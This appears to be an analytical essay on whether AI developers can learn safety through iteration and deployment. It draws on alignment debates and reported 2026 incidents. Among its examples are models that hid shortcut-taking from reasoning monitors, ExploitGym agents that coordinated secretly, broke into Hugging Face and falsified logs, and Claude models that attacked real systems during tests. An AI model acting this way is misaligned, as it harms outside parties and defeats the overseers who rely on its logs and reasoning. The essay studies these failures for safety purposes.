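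The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less, but features that usually accompany shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If shortcuts themselves also rose by 26 percent, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. A developer who tracked only the model's talk of cheating would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

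It is less clear how much this matters for models that people use. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models too. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well monitors could read those models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A small or weak penalty may do little damage. Redwood Research describes similar accidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and warns that they can hide intentional misbehaviour in real use. It also acknowledges that Anthropic does not rely much on written reasoning when it argues that its models are safe. All three companies made this mistake even though they were trying to avoid it or at least knew of the danger.

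Models that recognise tests and behave better in them pose a related problem. OpenAI has seen more of what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade or oversee it. The company considers this harmless in itself, but a model would need to do it to get around its safeguards, and it may stop writing this reasoning down.

Deployment may not expose a model that behaves well only in tests. Real use should bring out the bad behaviour, because users aren't testing the model, but the developer still needs a way to notice it. The model may misbehave only when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking, in which case the developer would see nothing wrong in tests or in ordinary use.

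Other faults depend on rare circumstances. At a billion conversations a day, a fault that appears in one conversation in 10 billion would come up about once every ten days, and somebody would have to recognise it among all the other conversations. If a fault requires a situation that no user has yet created, such as a model running a bank's security without supervision, more use of the present kind will never reveal it. The developer would first encounter it when someone gave the model that job. Faults can also pass from one model to the next through training data, and Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites evidence that this can happen even when developers filter the data.

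### Slow harms with no incident to report

Some harms are too gradual and too widespread for anyone to report. Leaded petrol is the standard historical example. Engines ran more smoothly on it and drivers were satisfied, but no laboratory trial was long or large enough to measure how decades of exhaust fumes would affect people's brains. No AI case is well documented yet, although Florida's allegation that ChatGPT weakens critical thinking would be one if researchers confirmed it.

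Some public health experts did object to the lead additive, though, soon after workers died in 1924 at plants that made it. They relied on what people already knew about lead as a poison, and for decades trial and error on the roads added little to that knowledge.

A harm of this kind can be undetectable in any one person and still fairly easy to measure in a study. If years of heavy chatbot use lowered people's scores on a reasoning test by 2 points, on a scale where most people score within 15 points of the average, nobody would notice the drop in themselves. But a trial that assigned about 900 people to heavy use and 900 to very little would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A developer could examine billions of conversations and learn less about the effect, because the conversations contain no comparison group.

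Such a study gets harder to run as more people use chatbots at school and at work. Researchers will struggle to find people who don't use them, and those people will be unusual in other ways. It is therefore best to start measuring before nearly everyone uses chatbots.

### Wentworth's argument that iteration hides problems

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a general case against relying on trial and error. He accepts that engineers in most fields succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that humanity will probably be fine if this process works for AI too, and that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly those where it fails. He concludes that people who want to reduce that risk should concentrate on how the process could fail.

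Some of Wentworth's reasons concern a sudden jump in ability or a model that deliberately deceives its makers. He thinks simpler problems are more likely, such as people training models in ways that hide faults. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some bugs, but they also write code that fails without showing an error, and customers are no better off. Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's answers, similarly rewards a model both for doing well and for making mistakes that people overlook.

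He also argues that people often don't know what to look for. In his example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly and the plans spread around the world, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing how well it generates power would not have prompted anyone to ask.

His last reason comes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Trial and error is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but bad at helping Bob work out whether he should, because there is no quick measure of success. A developer that improves its product against the nearest available measure will gradually score higher on that measure while giving people less of what they wanted.

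### How well the argument fits the record

Google's training run comes close to directly demonstrating the dashboard problem, because the visible sign of the fault shrank while the fault itself grew. The GPT-4o update fits Christiano's point almost as well, since OpenAI both trained and tested the model on approval and ended up with one too strongly optimized for it.

But GPT-4o is also evidence against the claim that training on human ratings makes problems harder to see, because the training made this problem so obvious that users complained within days. Wentworth could reply that OpenAI overshot, and that a slightly weaker signal would have produced flattery nobody minded. That seems right, and it means we can infer little from visible failures about how many mild ones remain.

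The mental health figures are also partial evidence against his argument. OpenAI did not know what to look for at first, but unlike the owner of the fusion generator, it could find out by watching people use the product for a purpose it had not planned for. It did learn what to ask, though late for some of those people.

His argument is strongest for faults that leave no sign and for slow harms, because developers may have nothing to notice. It is weakest when monitors can still read an agent's reasoning. OpenAI says this reasoning is generally easy to monitor today but may not remain so. The developers' policy of not training on the reasoning is meant to keep it easy to monitor for longer, but the three accidents show that they need to enforce the policy better.

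The argument's division between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails is also too neat. A developer might find most faults by trial and error, and what it learned from them could help with the few it missed. The value of this partial success depends on how dangerous the remaining faults are, which Wentworth and his critics judge very differently.

### Can testing show what a model is really like?

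Max Harms, an AI safety researcher and novelist, replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He agrees with Wentworth that gradually improving an AI until it reliably accepts correction would probably fail, and thinks trying it with a superintelligence would be reckless. He disagrees that anyone can know it would fail. With a cautious team, tight security and researchers studying the model's internal workings, he gives it roughly an 11 percent chance:

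0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

The three numbers are his rough chances of surviving a sudden jump in ability, deception by the model, and confusion about what the developers want. He offers them as thinking aloud. Multiplying them is valid only if the dangers are independent, and they may not be, because a much more capable model would probably also be better at deception.

Harms compares testing a model with testing whether a student understands algebra. A student who solves one equation may have cheated or memorised the answer. If the student also does well on harder questions, essays and an exam without the teacher in the room, it becomes reasonable to believe they understand, because each test adds some evidence even though none is proof on its own.

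Wentworth replied that training can select only for a model's outputs, and almost any internal process may produce good-looking answers. He also thinks people who rely on indirect evidence usually misunderstand what they are measuring so badly that they may not know whether a result should reassure them.

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement between Harms and Wentworth. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and sound models pass a test 95 percent of the time. If faulty models pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to about 12 percent. If faulty models also pass 95 percent of the time, the chance stays at 20 percent. If training has made faulty models more likely to pass than sound ones, a pass raises the chance slightly above 20 percent. Harms expects most tests to resemble the first case, while Wentworth thinks developers can't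 tell which case applies.

Examining a model's internal workings might reveal faults that never show up in conversation. Harms notes that researchers can already run crude checks for deception this way, and thinks the checks have some value even though they are far from reliable. Audits that deliberately put a model in difficult situations can also find faults before customers do. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other failures. Like other tests on chosen prompts, such audits don't show how often these failures happen in real use.

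### Bowman's bumpers

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, turned this reply into a plan in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman thinks developers probably won't understand how to align the first human-level AI systems in time, but can still catch and correct their mistakes.

Under his plan, the developer audits a model repeatedly during training, using many different methods, including studies of its internal workings. If an audit turns up a warning sign, researchers look for the approximate cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again with a change aimed at that cause. They repeat this until the warning signs stop. Then they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it, and if a serious warning sign appears, they look for the cause again. His plan therefore treats deployment as a second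 line of defence, whereas OpenAI's doctrine relies on it more to find out what can go wrong.

In support, Bowman cites an Anthropic trial, run under favourable conditions, in which several independent methods revealed facts about a model that ordinary testing did not readily show. He also wrote that thorough testing might have caught essentially every naturally occurring case of misalignment. In one small example, Anthropic found an early version of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and partly corrected this by adjusting its training.

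Bowman acknowledges the main weakness, which is close to the one Wentworth raises. If a developer keeps retraining until a model passes the checks, it may end up choosing a model that is good at passing them. Bowman says the seriousness of this problem depends on the quality and variety of the checks, and on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

A simple model shows how much those two things matter. Assume that each check misses half of all misaligned models, that sound models always pass, and that the developer releases the first model to pass every check:

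| Attempts that produce a misaligned model | Chance the released model is misaligned, with six independent checks | With three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 90% | 12% | 53% |
| 99% | 61% | 93% |

Six mediocre checks are enough to make the released model probably safe if misalignment is fairly uncommon, but they give false confidence if almost every attempt goes wrong. The table leaves out what developers learn from each failure, which should make later attempts better. It also assumes that the checks fail independently. Six checks that all depend on reading the model's reasoning could fail together, in which case they would count as only one.

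Bowman proposes testing the checks by having a team that knows exactly how they work try to build a misaligned model that passes all of them. If the team succeeds, the developer has to improve the checks. If it fails, that is only modestly reassuring, because there are many kinds of misaligned model the team did not think of.

He expects the plan to stop working once models are far better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because the models may find ways past the checks that no human tester would find. He hopes that by then developers will have trustworthy human-level systems to do much of the safety research for them. Wentworth's essay contains an objection to relying on AI advice. A medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder, and one AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode while another says the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough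 chemistry to tell which adviser is right, and the obvious test, mixing the powder himself, could cause an explosion.

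## What if a single failure is too large to learn from?

Learning from failure works only if someone survives to learn and society can bear the loss. A system can meet every other condition and still not meet these. Its developer may notice a failure at once, find the cause within an hour and release a fix the same day, but the fix will come too late for anyone the failure has already killed.

In an invented example, fault A will cause 100 crashes that kill one person each, and fault B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people at once. On average, each kills 100 people. If engineers recognise fault A after five crashes and repair it immediately, they save the other 95 people. With fault B, they will probably never see anything wrong, and if they do, all 100,000 people will already be dead, so learning from use prevents none of the expected deaths. The earlier formula for harm while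 learning does not show this difference because it uses average severity.

### One update, millions of cars

Cars partly meet this condition. A crash rarely kills more than a few people, and investigators can study it before the next one. But software makes driving errors less independent than they are among human drivers, because if two million cars install the same update, they all have any fault it contains.

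Most shared faults cause crashes one at a time, because each crash needs particular circumstances, such as low sun on a certain road. A fault triggered in every car at once, such as by a date that the software mishandles, would be much worse. Suppose 100,000 cars are driving themselves when the trigger comes, and one in 1,000 crashes. There would be 100 crashes within minutes, before anyone could repair the software. If only 1 percent of those cars had received the faulty update, there would be one crash. A staged rollout limits the size of a shared failure if the trigger comes before the rollout is complete. An attacker who took over a carmaker's update system could cause the same kind of failure on purpose.

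Even this disaster would be limited, because only so many cars are on the road at once and plenty of people would be left to investigate. But the loss would be limited only for society, not for the victims. Many victims of past crashes had not agreed to take part. Naibel Benavides Leon was standing beside a parked car, and Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road. Tesla points out that its drivers consent to their responsibilities, but pedestrians do not. A society might reasonably decide that the lives later versions save are worth the risk, but it is harder to justify a company making that decision alone.

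### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a flawed program and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on Modal but did not breach Modal's own platform.

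OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

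According to the investigators, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring software. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the agents were after the test's solutions. But within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and they believed that the software would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

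Impossible tasks were part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but over 90 percent of the agents already established on the board joined in.

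The break-in followed several smaller failures that OpenAI could have learned from:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents taking this same test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
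| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed some security gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the attack |

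So the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as missed opportunities, and OpenAI accepts that some should have led to a faster response. The June alert is the most troubling because OpenAI's monitoring caught a survivable failure and staff traced the activity to its source two weeks before the break-in, yet they carried on.

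The repair in early July also fell short. It wiped the message board as a side effect, but agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI had closed the routes the agents had used without changing their tendency to look for new ones.

OpenAI has since made much larger changes. It locked away the main model, paused some training, and built stronger barriers between its tests and the internet. Software must now monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. That rule addresses the mistake in June more directly than better monitoring would. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken.

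OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor's designers had not seen.

The harm was contained, and people learned a great deal from it. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and the public had an independent account of the agents' behaviour within seven weeks, far sooner than NHTSA has usually reached a conclusion about Tesla. But luck may have helped contain the harm. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, ended together early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

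The investigators' inquiry also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, and both sides agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts, and they say it was often unreliable. They also say that some of their editing decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

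Developers can easily trace agents' failures, and so learn from them, only as long as the agents can't alter the logs. The investigators found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The examples were small trials aimed at fooling the scoring software, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

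The break-in also happened during testing, and most of the damage was done by a model that OpenAI had not released and never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the inquiry, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave that model's public release date as 9 July, two days before the break-in. But the agents in the test ran without the product's normal safeguards. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during this test.

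We can therefore infer little from the incident about what the released product would do, but it is strong evidence that a developer can expose the public to risk without releasing anything. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, just as pedestrians have not agreed to take part in Tesla's.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic searched its own records and, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, reported three break-ins by its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other companies to do similar reviews. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case that had gone unnoticed since January.

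All four happened during cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and left the connection open. In its fuller assessment that September, Anthropic described what each model did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
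- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

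Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its task and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

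This correction matters because the right fix depends on the cause. If the wrong internet setting had been the whole cause, changing it would have been enough. Anthropic has instead added tests for the behaviour itself. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, which is a real improvement but still a high rate. The simulation may not reliably predict behaviour in real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

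Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic tightened its rules for outside testers, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

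Each of these incidents involved one agent at a time, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened. They were less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but both companies had seen milder versions of the behaviour before and had not expected it to do this much damage.

### The first critical try

Everyone involved in these incidents got another chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that there would be no second chance with a sufficiently capable misaligned AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he writes that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system able to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. While Wentworth's argument is mainly about failures that people don't notice, Yudkowsky's would hold even if everyone noticed the failure, because nobody would survive to learn from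 it.

He accepts that developers can learn many things from weaker systems first, but doubts whether they will learn the right things. They have to train a system in settings where its mistakes are harmless and then rely on it in settings where they aren't. A more capable system also has options that a weaker one lacked, so new problems may appear and problems that a patch had suppressed may return.

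Yudkowsky gives deception as an example. A model has to be fairly capable before it can behave well just to mislead its developers. If alignment problems appear one after another and deception comes about midway, around half of them will first appear after models have started to deceive. Developers would then have to look for those later problems using evidence they could no longer trust.

Replying in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that AI could permanently take power from people, and that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often treats this second point as if it meant that developers can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The two claims are quite different, since engineers preparing a rocket's first crewed flight also have to get it right the first time, but they can test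 the engines and fly the rocket empty beforehand.

Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from earlier trials, since they can build small models that show alignment failures and try to correct them. He also doubts that systems will leap suddenly from safe to deadly. Developers train models continuously as they become more capable, and a system that could overpower humanity would come after others that could do slightly less. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, move on to the remaining problems.

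He is more pessimistic about institutions, because a company can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to act on what it has learned until it is too late. OpenAI's response to the June alert is a small example. The evidence was available, but the test continued because nothing forced it to stop.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. As Christiano would expect, the agents tried to deceive in a system whose failure people survived, and they discussed these attempts openly in their reasoning. But the message board came back after a first patch, and Yudkowsky warns that problems may return in this way.

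In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Nobody has a good way to measure that distance, so her estimate is best read as an expression of alarm. Her claim that this may be the last clear warning is easier to assess. She reasons that these agents were trying to fool scoring software and made little effort to hide from people. More capable agents that did try to hide might leave investigators much less to find.

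### Do the lessons carry over?

Yudkowsky and Christiano leave open how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the assumption that most of them do apply, because it expects progress to be continuous. But nobody can test a safeguard against a superhuman system before one exists. Anyone planning to build one has to extrapolate from weaker systems, whether they rely on theory, experiments or studies of a model's internal workings.

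Developers can still make each extrapolation smaller. They can increase a model's abilities in smaller increments, limit what it can reach, and wait for results before building the next one. Some invented numbers show when this helps. Suppose one large jump in capability has a 40 percent chance of defeating the safeguards, and nobody can recover if it does. Splitting the jump into ten steps, each with a 5 percent chance of failure, doesn't make failure any less likely, since

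1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The benefit comes from recovery. If developers can recover from nine out of ten failures, the chance of an unrecoverable failure is 0.5 percent at each step and about 5 percent over all ten steps.

| Assumption about the last step | Chance of an unrecoverable failure overall |
|---|---|
| It is like the other nine | 5% |
| A failure there is always unrecoverable | 9% |
| A failure there is unrecoverable, and there is a 50% chance of one | 52% |

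Christiano's expectations are closer to the top row and Yudkowsky's to the bottom one, or worse. In the bottom row, nearly all the danger is in the tenth step, so care in the first nine hardly matters. The incidents so far can't show which row is right, but they suggest that developers recognise kinds of failure more easily than they predict their severity. Anthropic says its four incidents involved no new kind of misalignment, but changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. That correction would be useful for most faults, but when a fault's harm has no upper limit, developers most need to predict how severe it could be.

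Smaller steps also take time, so a company that takes them alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown so that safety and security research has time to keep up with models' abilities.

### Why developers test for the worst misuse before release

A model can also contribute to an enormous loss by doing what its user asks, such as helping to make a dangerous pathogen or disable a country's power supply. A contagious disease spreads without further help from the model, so one user's success among billions of conversations could kill millions of people. Anything the developer learned from that success would come too late to prevent those deaths.

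Learning from deployment works better for ordinary misuse. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company disrupted operations including scams, influence campaigns and cyberattacks between December 2025 and August 2026, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A scammer usually has to make many attempts, and most do limited harm, so the developer has time to notice a pattern. The report also covers biological misuse, where a developer can learn from attempts it stops, but a single successful attempt could cause unacceptable harm.

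For the largest harms, developers therefore try to find out what a model could do before many people can use it. They switch off its safeguards, because a refusal would hide an ability that someone might later unlock. Then they give it tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous work. If it does well enough, they add protections, restrict access or hold it back.

OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-5.6, which was unusually good at cybersecurity. Notebookcheck reports that the company showed the model's abilities to the US government and at first limited access to selected partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, says staff had spent several weeks attacking the model's protections to find weaknesses. OpenAI released the model generally about two weeks later.

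A track record can't replace these tests. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and delaying a release would cost $1 billion. Delay is worthwhile if the chance that it would avert the catastrophe is more than 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is lower would take about 3,000 similar releases without a catastrophe. No developer has nearly that many, so developers have to judge from indirect evidence and accept that some delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. For this kind of danger, Brundage seems clearly right to object to demanding overwhelming evidence before holding a model back.

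The tests can still miss abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out than the testers did. A mistake at this stage is permanent if the model is open-weight.

The tests themselves have also become dangerous. OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models broke into real systems during this kind of test, with their safeguards deliberately switched off. OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the tests that led to its agents' break-in. Developers can't simply stop running such tests, because they would then be releasing models without knowing what the models could do. They need to contain a model under test at least as securely as one they sell.
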